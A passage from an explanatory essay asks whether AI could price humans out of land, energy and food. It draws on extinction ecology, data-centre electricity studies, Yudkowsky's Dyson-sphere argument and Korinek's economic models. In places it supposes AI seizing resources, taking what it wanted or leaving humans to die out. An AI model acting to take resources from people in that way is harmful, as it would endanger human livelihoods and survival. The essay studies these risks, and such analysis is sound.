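The weaker species is now certain to die out, but after a century it still holds more than 4 percent of the landscape. It takes over 1,200 years to shrink to a thousandth of its former extent, and anyone counting extinctions during that time would record it as a survivor.

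Where a species lives strongly affects its risk of extinction. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera of plants and animals have died out since 1500, and that 76 percent of them lived only on islands. Islands hold about a fifth of the world's plant and animal species. Introduced species are the main cause of extinction on islands, while hunting, other overuse and habitat loss are at least as important on the mainland. Island species often have little experience of mammalian predators and nowhere to retreat.

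### Humans as the newcomer

South America lost many large mammals quickly, but long after the interchange. Giant ground sloths, glyptodonts (armoured relatives of armadillos) and other very large animals died out there roughly 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, when humans were present. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* (2026) describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether hunting, a changing climate or both killed them. Any extinctions caused by hunting would be further examples of extinction by predation.

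Since then, people and their livestock have become most of the world's large land mammals by weight. By one widely cited estimate, all large land mammals, including people and livestock, now contain about 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon, up from about 0.04 billion before the extinctions of the last ice age. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* notes that the wild ones now contain less carbon than they did then, so people and livestock account for the whole increase.

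These figures are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the early figure is very uncertain. If ancient herds were larger, the total weight of wild mammals has fallen more than the estimate implies. Researchers also disagree about how many wild mammals are left. One calculation puts the combined weight of 158 wild species at 55 million tonnes, which Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject as unreasonably high in *Reply to Santini et al.* Even 55 million tonnes would be only about a twentieth of the weight of all large land mammals, assuming that carbon makes up 15 percent of live weight.

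Most of this shift happened through changes in land use. Livestock take up 26 percent of the world's land surface and feed crops a third of its arable land, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. Pasture covers 70 percent of the deforested land in the Amazon. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the global decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use and other human impacts.

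When people clear a habitat and the species in it die out, ecologists usually record the cause as habitat loss rather than competition. A rancher who clears forest for cattle takes the land on which monkeys' fruit grows, though he doesn't eat the fruit and may have nothing against monkeys. In the argument about AI, this counts as losing a contest for a limiting resource, and a solar farm on former cropland would affect people in much the same way. The small number of extinctions that ecologists attribute to competition is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Most of the evidence behind it comes from newcomers that live in a habitat roughly as they find it, whereas an AI economy that built on land would convert the habitat, as the rancher does.

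Some species have prospered under humans. Cattle, pigs and chickens are abundant because people want meat, milk and eggs, while several kinds of opossum live alongside people without being useful. Usefulness gives animals a claim on land that wild species lack, but only while people use them. *Uncoupling Meat* cites forecasts that growing meat from cells could free up to 99 percent of the land now used for meat production. Cattle might then lose that land, much as horses lost their work to engines.

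### Why the record gives no odds for humans

Introduced species contributed to a third of recorded animal extinctions. That is a share of the species that died out, so it cannot be used to forecast how likely a species is to die out when a newcomer arrives. Calculating that risk would also require counting all the species that met a newcomer and survived, and nobody has a full count of those. For example, 100 extinctions after meetings with a stronger competitor would mean a risk of 50 percent if 200 species had such a meeting, but 1 percent if 10,000 did.

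The 102 lost genera in Wiens and Saban's study are 0.45 percent of the 22,760 that conservation experts have assessed. This figure covers losses from all causes over five centuries, so it doesn't measure how often genera die out after meeting a superior competitor. Many of the assessed genera may never have met one. Counting only those that did would require a way to recognise superiority in advance, but biologists often infer it from the outcome, which is circular in much the way that Hardin's critics described.

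We could learn little about humans even from a reliable average across snails, ferns and island birds, because humans differ from them in ways that could make us safer or more vulnerable. People live on every continent, can see a competitor coming, and can make laws about who may use land. But an AI economy could spread everywhere people live, leaving them no more of a refuge than a bird has on a small island. Ricciardi (2007) thinks prehistoric interchanges are a limited guide even to modern invasions, because species now spread several orders of magnitude faster and reach every region at once. Superintelligence would differ even more from anything in the fossil record.

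## Whether humans and AI need the same resources

People and AI compete for a resource only if it is scarce and one side's use leaves less for the other. They can both buy the same thing, such as electricity, or want different things that need the same input, such as crops and solar power, which both take up sunlit land.

| What people need | What AI needs | Where the two meet |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for homes and work | Electricity for computing | Directly, on the same grid |
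| Water for drinking and crops | Water for cooling | Directly, where both draw on one supply |
| Land for housing | Sites for data centres | Directly, mostly near towns and power lines |
| Phones and computers | Servers | Directly, in memory chips and metals such as copper |
| Food | Solar power | Through land and sunlight |
| Heating and fertiliser | Gas-fired power | Through natural gas |
| Breathable air and a mild climate | Neither | Nowhere |

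The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Nobody will outbid people for breathable air, but AI would have little reason of its own to keep the air breathable. People could lose it the way monkeys lose their fruit when a rancher clears the forest for pasture.

AI also has substitutes that people lack. A data centre can often use less water for cooling if it uses more electricity, and that electricity can come from gas, wind or sunlight, whereas people have no substitute for food or drinking water. In a shortage, AI may switch to another resource before anyone goes without. But if it can afford to keep buying the scarce resource, people have fewer ways to adapt.

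### Electricity

Electricity offers the best evidence of competition so far, because American grids publish detailed prices. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, according to Power Magazine. It holds capacity auctions, normally three years ahead, in which it pays power plants to promise to be available. In the auction for 2024/25, a megawatt of capacity cost $28.92 a day, according to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In the July 2026 auction, for 2028/29, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts for $16.4 billion, or about $325 a day per megawatt (PJM, 2026). It would have paid more without a temporary price cap.

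PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of that $16.4 billion, or 38 percent, to data centres, Utility Dive reported. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them. Much of this money pays for capacity that data centres may never use. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, about $6.2 billion of it for data centres not yet built, according to Utility Dive.

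AI is one of several causes. The consultancy E3 studied the first big jump, between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26, in a report that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has promoted. Even this report attributed about half of the increase to growing demand. It attributed the rest to power plant closures, new auction rules and other changes in supply.

The effect on households is much smaller than the auction prices suggest. If $6.3 billion a year were split evenly among PJM's 67 million people, each would pay about $94, but businesses, including the data centres, pay part of it. According to Utility Dive, capacity made up about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025, and wholesale costs are only part of a household's bill.

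Studies disagree even on whether data centres raise those bills. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres lowered the average American household's rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. They explain that many of a grid's costs are fixed, so higher sales can reduce the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on plants and wires, plus 4 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour, and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. It has to charge 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to break even. A data centre then buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and pushes the fuel cost up to 4.5 cents. If the existing plants and wires can meet the extra demand, the price falls to 12.8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on new ones, the price rises to 16.2 cents.

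Companies may build data centres in states where power is getting cheaper, which would make it look as if data centres don't raise prices. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would grow. The method works only if the highway plan affects electricity prices solely through data centres, after allowing for population and economic output.

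Other estimates are positive but small. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) finds that data centres arriving between 2010 and 2024 raised household electricity rates by 2.1 percent. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania on data centres added between 2020 and 2025. The working paper estimates that they raised prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households, about 4 percent of the price rise in those years, and by $5.40 for industry, about 15 percent. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more a month.

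The effect may be growing. Watten and colleagues have no data after 2024, and they warn that supply limits could reverse their result. Storrow (2026) reports in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that American retail electricity prices rose 2.5 percent more than inflation in 2025. A literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, attributes the increase to various regional causes rather than to demand alone.

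The effect on wholesale electricity prices is clearer. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate that data centres had raised these prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025, and expect the figure to reach 12.3 percent by 2028. About half of generators' extra revenue goes to power plants that would have been running anyway. That half is economic rent, so the owners of existing plants gain from the scarcity that costs households money.

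A forecast for Texas gives the largest effect on households. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced data centres that would together draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, the data centres add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs in summer, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If developers can build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase drops to 0.92 cents.

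The average American household paid 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), so 1.64 cents would add about 9 percent. That would hurt some people, and CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that poorer rural households bear a disproportionate share of such costs. But it is not nearly enough to price people out of electricity. Supply can grow, and how fast it grows largely determines what people pay.

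### Memory chips, water and land

AI has had a much larger effect on the price of memory chips. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, though some of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

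The big cloud companies have kept buying memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that it will take 47 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics are finding it harder to absorb the cost. By June even Apple had raised its prices, according to the Japanese site Cloud Watch (2026). This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about AI, in which the buyer who gets more value from a scarce input keeps buying and others buy less.

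Scarcity may not explain the whole increase in memory prices, because a few companies make most of the world's memory and can gain by holding back supply. Yu (2026), in *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain*, reports that the price rises have become an antitrust issue. Chipmakers can also build more factories, though that takes years. So far, AI's largest effect on prices has been on memory, which is used in products people can survive without, such as new phones.

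These studies cover water and land in far less detail. Households and data centres rarely bid against each other for water, so a shortage is more likely to lead to restrictions than to a visible price rise. Watten and colleagues list water use, noise and air pollution as common local complaints, and note that roughly 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data centre near them.

People who can't outbid a data centre can still vote against it. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. Technology companies had tried to head off such opposition in March by pledging at the White House to protect consumers from higher electricity prices. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that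 the companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

### A treeline between humans and AI

At present rates of growth, AI's need for land would stay small for decades. Kay, Kilian and Taylor, in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cite a projection that data centres' demand for power will double from 40 gigawatts to 80 by 2031. Bardi puts average sunlight at the best sites on Earth at 200 watts per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, generating 40 gigawatts would take 1,000 square kilometres of panels. Panels over a tenth of the world's land would produce about 15,000 times as much. Demand would reach that level in about 70 years if it doubled every five years, or in about 14 years if superintelligence made it double every year.

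Bardi thinks geography would protect people to some extent. Solar panels work best in flat, dry, sunny places such as the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia, where few people have ever lived. They work less well at high latitudes and in tropical rainforests, where cloud cuts their sunlight by 40 to 60 percent. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. He compares the boundary to the treeline on a mountain. Trees overshadow the grass below the treeline, but above it the cold hampers the movement of nutrients between a tree's roots and leaves, so grass grows there without competition from trees.

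AI would then move away from Earth altogether, because solar power is more plentiful in space. A panel in orbit can receive 1,360 watts per square metre with no clouds or night, nearly seven times the average at the best sites on the ground. Bardi puts the effective advantage at ten to fifteen times. AI would have to get rid of waste heat and shield its circuits from radiation, but he considers both problems solvable. It would also need minerals, which it might mine on the Moon, Mars or the asteroids. He generally expects AI to leave Earth's surface alone because it would no longer have much need for it.

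The comparison with trees has a weakness. Grass survives above the treeline because trees can't live there, but trees will spread into a meadow even if the soil is better in the next valley. Likewise, a solar panel in a cloudy forest still collects about half the light it would get under a clear sky, so AI could use that land if the deserts didn't supply enough power.

Bardi's argument works better if AI's limiting resource is minerals rather than sunlight. If AI had material for only a limited number of solar panels, it would put them where they collect the most sunlight, first in deserts and later in orbit. But if AI learned to mine asteroids cheaply, minerals would no longer limit it, and it could fill orbit with panels and cover France as well.

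Even the peaceful outcome would leave people worse off in some ways. Bardi expects AI to mine the remaining ores, leaving fewer people, with fewer machines, who live partly by recycling the ruins of the present civilisation. He also sees some room for mutualism, in which both sides gain. Living cells may make certain organic compounds better than anything AI could build in space, which would give AI a reason to keep Earth's climate stable.

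### The price of Earth's sunlight

A simpler version of the space argument holds that superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues against this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. AI would have to leave a gap in the sphere to let through the sunlight that keeps Earth alive.

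Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius of 6,371 kilometres. By the time the light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Earth's share is therefore r²/(4d²).

Yudkowsky argues that even this would require AI to give something up, and that AI with no interest in people would have no reason to do so. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. Yudkowsky doesn't think people could count on buying the sunlight either, since AI could probably produce more with it than they could. He also doubts that AI would settle for a modest amount of power, because a company whose AI was content with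 little would go on to build a more ambitious one.

He adds that keeping people alive would not take a whole solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. AI that cared about people could keep them alive on Earth's sunlight alone, so he thinks the size of the solar system does not affect the argument. But the 800 gigawatts covers only the energy bodies use. Crops typically turn less than a hundredth of the sunlight that falls on them into food, and people also need homes and heating.

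A superintelligence would give up so little by leaving Earth its sunlight that even slight concern for people might be enough to make it do so. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay attributes this view to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and says that Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, broadly agrees. Other comments use Yudkowsky's example of Arnault to argue against him. One puts Arnault's charitable giving at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 percent of his wealth. That percentage is more than a million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Another comment points out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which may be easier to grant than a request for a gift.

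Several commenters reply that a little concern might not be enough. Arnault chooses his own causes, and people would be only one of many things on which AI could spend a small part of its wealth. Leaving Earth intact would mean giving up its metals and rock as well as some sunlight. If AI took those materials, people would need artificial habitats with their own air and food, which would take far more resources than leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere. AI might also care about people in a way they would hate, for instance by keeping them as pets or preserving a distorted version of them.

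The reply that AI might care slightly about people doesn't refute Yudkowsky's arithmetic, because he was writing about AI that doesn't care about them at all. The dispute is over whether AI would care about people, how much and in what way, and none of that depends on the size of the Sun.

### While AI is confined to Earth

An AI willing to give up a millionth of its potential resources for people's sake would save everyone once it could collect sunlight throughout the solar system, but it might save very few people before then. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times what Earth receives. On Earth alone, a millionth of the land is about 150 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Liechtenstein. A millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth is about 170 gigawatts, which is too little to power eight billion human bodies even if people could live on sunlight directly.

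Competition for farmland belongs to this earlier period, as do the price rises of 2025 and 2026. The abundant resources of space can help people only if they keep enough land and food through that period. If a solar panel in orbit produces ten to fifteen times as much energy as one on the ground, AI gains by moving once the orbital panel costs less than ten to fifteen times as much as the ground panel and its land. Expensive land would therefore make AI leave sooner, but people would have to pay the same high prices until it left.

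After the move, Earth's sunlight would be a negligible part of what AI could collect. People would then be safe if they could still enforce their claim to the planet, or if AI cared even slightly about them and Earth's other resources were worth little to it. AI that didn't care about people at all might come back for the minerals, since Bardi himself thinks some could still be convenient to mine on Earth.

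## How humans could be priced out of land and energy

While AI remains on Earth, people could lose their land and energy through ordinary sales, even if everyone keeps their contracts and nobody means any harm. Economists have described how a peaceful market could get there, in four steps:

1. A machine that can do a person's work earns more than it costs to run and replace, so its owner builds another.
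2. Each new machine adds to the supply of labour, which lowers the pay for a given amount of work. Employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so human wages fall as well.
3. The machines need land, energy and minerals. These are fixed resources, meaning inputs whose supply nobody can expand, or only slowly, so their owners can charge more as demand grows.
4. Owners stop building machines when the next one would earn only its upkeep. By then, a person's wage may no longer cover food, let alone the rent on a piece of land.

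Gause's two species of *Paramecium* similarly multiplied until they had used up their entire food ration. In the market, pay corresponds to food.

### Korinek's model of humans and machines

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek turned this idea into a model that treats humans and machines as two populations of the same kind. Members of both absorb resources and supply labour. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that although "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," the economic function is the same. Each population's growth rate depends on how much its members absorb, and its size stays constant if each member absorbs exactly what it needs to subsist.

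In the simplest version, the economy produces a single good:

Y = T^α(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

- Y is total output.
- T is the amount of the fixed resource, such as land or energy.
- L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines.
- A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that each human and each machine does.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fixed resource matters. In a competitive market, its owners receive a share α of output as rent, and labour of both kinds earns the rest.

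The formula adds human and machine labour together, so a machine ten times as productive as a person can replace ten people at any task. Doubling the labour on the same land less than doubles output, because 1 − α is less than 1.

Suppose 40,000 people live on a million plots of land, α is 0.5 and A_h is 1. The economy produces 200,000 units of output a year, where one unit covers one person's subsistence for a year. Workers earn 2.5 units each, and landowners receive 0.1 units per plot. Someone who owns no land lives comfortably and can rent a plot for 4 percent of a year's wage.

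An inventor then builds a machine that is ten times as productive as a person and costs half as much to sustain. It earns 25 a year and its upkeep is 0.5, so investors build more. Pay falls as the number of machines grows, until there are about ten million of them and each earns only its upkeep. Output has risen fiftyfold, to 10 million units. But the yearly human wage has fallen from 2.5 to 0.05, and the yearly rent on a plot has risen from 0.1 to 5, a hundred times the wage.

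The wage of 0.05 doesn't depend on α or on the amount of land. A person does a tenth of a machine's work, and the machine's upkeep is half of a person's subsistence cost, so an employer will pay a person at most a twentieth of that cost. In symbols, the wage is s_m × A_h/A_m, where s_m is the subsistence cost of a machine and A_h/A_m is a person's productivity relative to a machine's. Rent or some other income has to supply the other 95 percent of what a person needs to live.

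If the 40,000 people own 25 plots each, their income rises from 5 to about 125 times subsistence cost. A person without land gets only 0.05 times subsistence cost and starves unless someone helps.

Competition between machines and wage earners closely parallels Tilman's R* rule, under which the species that can live on the lowest level of a resource wins. Machines can maintain their numbers when a unit of work pays 0.05, while people who live on wages alone need it to pay 1. Machines keep multiplying until pay falls to 0.05, far below what those people need. Landowners survive because they collect rent, which has no counterpart in Tilman's rule.

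### How many people and machines the land can support

Korinek also works out which combinations of human and machine populations an economy can sustain. He calls the efficient combinations the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until most people have only enough to survive. An economy's position on the frontier depends on who receives the rent from the fixed resource.

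The table continues the example above, but now both populations grow until each member's income just covers its subsistence cost. Machines that own land spend the rent to maintain more machines.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Wage as a share of human subsistence cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 1 million | 0 | 50% |
| People own all of it | 5.3 million | 9.5 million | 5% |
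| People own half | 3.9 million | 22.4 million | 3.3% |
| People own a tenth | 0.98 million | 36.1 million | 2.6% |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 40 million | 2.5% |

If the machines own no land, the economy can support five times as many people as before, because the machines earn their own upkeep and people receive all the rent from a much larger economy. Korinek points out that these machines could be human property or legally free, "emancipated but broke". The number of people is the same in both cases.

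As machines acquire land, the human population shrinks. If people own only a tenth of the land, there are about as many of them as there would be without machines. If they own none, they die out, and 40 million machines go on producing for one another. Korinek uses this case to reject the objection that an economy needs people to buy what it makes. Machines would buy the output, which would consist of energy, parts and new machines.

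People in rich countries limit how many children they have, so a society of human landowners might stay small and wealthy instead of growing to five million people at subsistence. The table therefore shows how many people the land could support and does not forecast the actual population.

According to Korinek, machines allow a larger human population only if (1 − α)A_m/s_m exceeds A_h/s_h, where A_m and A_h are the work done by a machine and a human, s_m is the machine's upkeep, and s_h is the human subsistence cost. If α is 0.5, a machine has to do more than twice as much work per unit of upkeep as a person. The machine in the example does 20 times as much.

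A machine that did one and a half times as much would be worse for people. On land already full of people, it would earn only three quarters of its upkeep, so nobody would gain by running it. But if it owned land, it could cover the shortfall from rent, and that land would support fewer people. Machines below the threshold only compete with people, even if they are more efficient, while machines above it can enrich people who own the fixed resources. Korinek thinks humans and machines live in symbiosis today, according to the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*.

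### Korinek's three exceptions

Korinek then lets the productivity of machines keep growing, in a more general version of the model with many goods. Human wages and the human population both tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Humans keep all the property, so that machines absorb only their upkeep. The ecological counterpart is protection.
- AI has no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human necessities. In ecology, this would be a case of separate niches.
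- AI cannot do without some good that only human labour can help produce. This corresponds to mutualism.

The property condition is stricter than it needs to be in the example above. Suppose people keep a tenth of the land while the productivity of machines rises another tenfold. Rent rises with output, so that tenth would support about 9.5 million people instead of just under a million. People die out in this economy only if their share of the land shrinks towards zero. This conclusion depends on the economy having a single good, so that whatever machines produce is as useful to people as food.

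Human owners' share might well shrink. Korinek (2018) suggests in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that AI could accumulate resources because it is more productive and more patient than people. It could also use its intelligence to extract rent from them, or take what it wanted.

The condition about resources is hard to meet because AI must have no use for *any* of the fixed inputs to human necessities. Similarly, in the Lotka–Volterra equations, a species can survive an ever-growing competitor only if their resource needs don't overlap at all. Crops and solar panels already both need sunlit land.

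The labour condition holds only if human work is essential to AI, not just useful. Human work would stop being essential once AI became self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. The condition also fails in Korinek's simple formula, where machines can replace human labour completely. People would still find work, but their wages would approach zero as the machines improved.

### A decline without famine

Korinek developed the argument further with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They show that wages need not fall if people can multiply everything that production requires. Suppose machines increase the supply of labour a hundredfold and investors also build a hundred times as many factories and tools. Each worker then has as much equipment as before and earns the same wage, although human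 wages are a far smaller share of output.

Fixed resources change that result. If production needs land and nobody can make more of it, each worker has less land to work with, and wages fall while rents rise. Workers can end up worse off even if production needs no land. Their wages might buy as many manufactured goods as before, but if rich people outbid them for homes near the city centre, they have to live further out and commute longer.

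Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to do well at first. The growing AI population would mostly use resources that people need little of, such as silicon, and people would benefit from its productivity. Later, competition for land and energy would become fierce. AI can keep getting cheaper to reproduce, since the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, whereas people need about as much food as they ever did.

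The human population could then decline without a famine. Korinek and Stiglitz think it would be enough for people to have fewer children because they felt they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for them. If women had 1.5 children on average and it took 2.1 to keep the population constant, each generation would be about 29 percent smaller than the last. After ten generations, 3.5 percent of the original number would remain. Birth rates fall for many reasons other than expensive land, so a shrinking population would not by itself show that AI was pricing people out.

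They also see ways to prevent this. AI might overcome one resource limit after another, as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels. Governments could tax land and distribute the revenue without reducing its supply, because nobody produces land. The law could also forbid people to sell their land and energy rights to AI, which would create what Korinek and Stiglitz call a human "reservation". People who used their own land would not have to pay its market price, however high it rose.

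### How far wages would fall

Korinek's population model compares economies that have finished adjusting. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the adjustment itself. They divide all human work into small tasks and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task a person can.

In this model, automation raises wages at first. Human labour remains scarce because production still needs people for the tasks machines can't do, and cheaper machine work makes those tasks more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that are left. In one simulation, wages climb until machines do about four fifths of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent, with nothing in the earlier rise to signal the fall.

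In Korinek and Suh's model, if full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With the paper's chosen values, the wage ends at a little over a third of its starting level, while the economy grows by 18 percent a year.

The economist Philip Trammell disputes that final wage. Korinek and Suh fitted a formula to today's economy and then changed it so that capital could fully replace labour, holding one other number constant. Trammell argues that they had no particular reason to hold that number constant, and that other choices could produce almost any final wage.

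Trammell thinks full automation need not lower wages. Adding robots that are exactly like workers is similar to adding people, and a larger population doesn't make everyone poorer if the amount of equipment grows in proportion. Wages can fall if investors move capital from tools that help people to machines that work alone. Otherwise, wages reliably fall only if machines are close to perfect substitutes for people and doubling all labour and capital less than doubles output. Scarce land could limit output in this way, but he thinks the effect is weak at present because a relatively small share of output goes to natural resources.

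How far wages fall in Korinek's formula depends heavily on the size of that share. With α at 0.5, as in the example above, a hundredfold increase in labour cuts wages by 90 percent. If α were 0.05, the same increase would cut them by only 21 percent, and halving them would take a millionfold increase. For the wage to fall from 2.5 to 0.05, labour would have to grow by a factor of about 10^34, far more than the Earth could hold.

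But the formula makes the strong assumption that land's share stays constant however crowded the economy becomes. Korinek and Stiglitz note that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share rises as labour and capital accumulate. For example, if every machine needed its own square metre of solar panels, land might cost very little until there was no room for more panels, and then suddenly become expensive. So the small share that natural resources receive today doesn't show that they would stay cheap.

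In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do. When they add a fixed resource, wages eventually collapse even then, because growth in the stock of machines slows while automation continues. In a simulation where the fixed resource receives 10 percent of output, wages peak after about 10 years, and human labour loses its scarcity value after about 25. The wage then equals what a unit of capital earns, which just covers wear and tear and the return that savers require, much as the human wage in the 5 percent example falls to a machine's upkeep. Korinek and Suh find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

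Technological progress could delay the fall in wages. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks innovation may outpace the growing scarcity of land and energy for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. He doesn't expect this to last, because even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding machines lowers wages, which can fall below what a human needs to survive, down to the cost of powering an AI. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends, public support or charity.

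In Korinek's model, innovation protects wages only until investors build more machines. Suppose a discovery doubles the output of the whole economy in the example. The human wage doubles from 5 to 10 percent of subsistence cost, but every machine also earns twice its upkeep. Investors therefore build more machines until there are about four times as many, and the human wage falls back to 5 percent. How long the gain lasts depends on how fast investors can build machines.

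Falling prices might not help either. In a lecture published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that wages will probably fall faster than the price of energy, and that food takes a lot of energy to produce. If wages fell by 90 percent and the price of food by half, a worker could buy only a fifth as much food as before.

### When cheap goods make land expensive

Land could also become more expensive even if no machines bid for it. If AI makes clothes, software and cars very cheap, people may spend the money they save on bidding against each other for houses. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this happens only if total real spending on automated goods falls, and lower prices don't guarantee that.

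Song's economy has an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a general-purpose resource. People can consume that resource directly, or firms can turn it into automated goods. Total rent is then

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

- p is the price of the fixed good and S is its supply, so pS is total rent.
- M is the total amount of the general-purpose resource.
- q is the cost of one automated good and X is the number that people buy, so qX is real spending on automated goods.
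- β and γ measure how strongly people want the fixed good and the general-purpose resource.

Suppose β equals γ, M is 100 and people spend 40 on automated goods, so rent is 60. Automation then cuts the cost of those goods by 90 percent. If people buy five times as many, they spend 20 and rent rises to 80. If they buy ten times as many, they still spend 40 and rent stays the same. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40. The result depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more of the cheap goods.

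Rent could also rise only from 60 to 100, even if spending on automated goods fell to nothing. By contrast, the rent on a plot in the example based on Korinek's model rose fiftyfold.

Song's result assumes that competition keeps the price of automated goods equal to their cost, and that after buying those goods, everyone divides what is left between land and the general-purpose resource in the same proportions. It also assumes that nobody can add to the supply of the fixed good, so higher rents don't lead to new building. The model leaves out wages, so it can't show what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI.

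The most important assumption for the argument about AI is that only consumers buy the fixed good. Song's firms make automated goods without land, whereas Korinek's machines need it to produce anything. If firms in Song's model spend a share λ of their revenue on land, total rent becomes (β/γ)(M − (1 − λ)qX) + λqX, or 100 − (1 − 2λ)qX with the numbers above.

If firms spend 20 percent of their revenue on land, Song's rule still holds, and rent falls from 76 to 64 when spending on automated goods rises from 40 to 60. If firms spend 80 percent, the same increase in spending raises rent from 124 to 136. The rule reverses once land takes a larger share of firms' revenue than of the money people have left after buying automated goods. Song's result therefore applies to AI that uses little land to make cheap goods for people, but if AI needs a great deal of land or energy, rent could rise instead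 of falling.

Song also shows that a fixed resource can lose its value if technology makes each unit more productive. In one simulation, demand for the automated good stays constant while the technology improves, and the rent on a fixed stock of computing hardware falls from 64 to almost nothing. Better crops or solar panels could lower the rent on land in the same way if only people needed it. In Korinek's model, though, demand grows, because cheaper food or power also makes machines cheaper to maintain, so it becomes profitable to build more of them.

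## What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee

Economists' main objection to comparing humans to a weaker species is that people and AI could trade. The marsupials could not trade with the placental mammals, but a person who is worse than AI at everything could still do some of its work, and both could gain. The economist David Ricardo formalised this idea in 1817.

A party has an absolute advantage in a good if it can produce more of it than another party can from the same inputs. It has a comparative advantage if its opportunity cost, the amount of other goods it gives up to produce that good, is lower. AI could have an absolute advantage in every good but not a comparative advantage in every good, because being relatively better at one thing means being relatively worse at another.

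Yudkowsky thinks comparative advantage offers people no protection, but he illustrates the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
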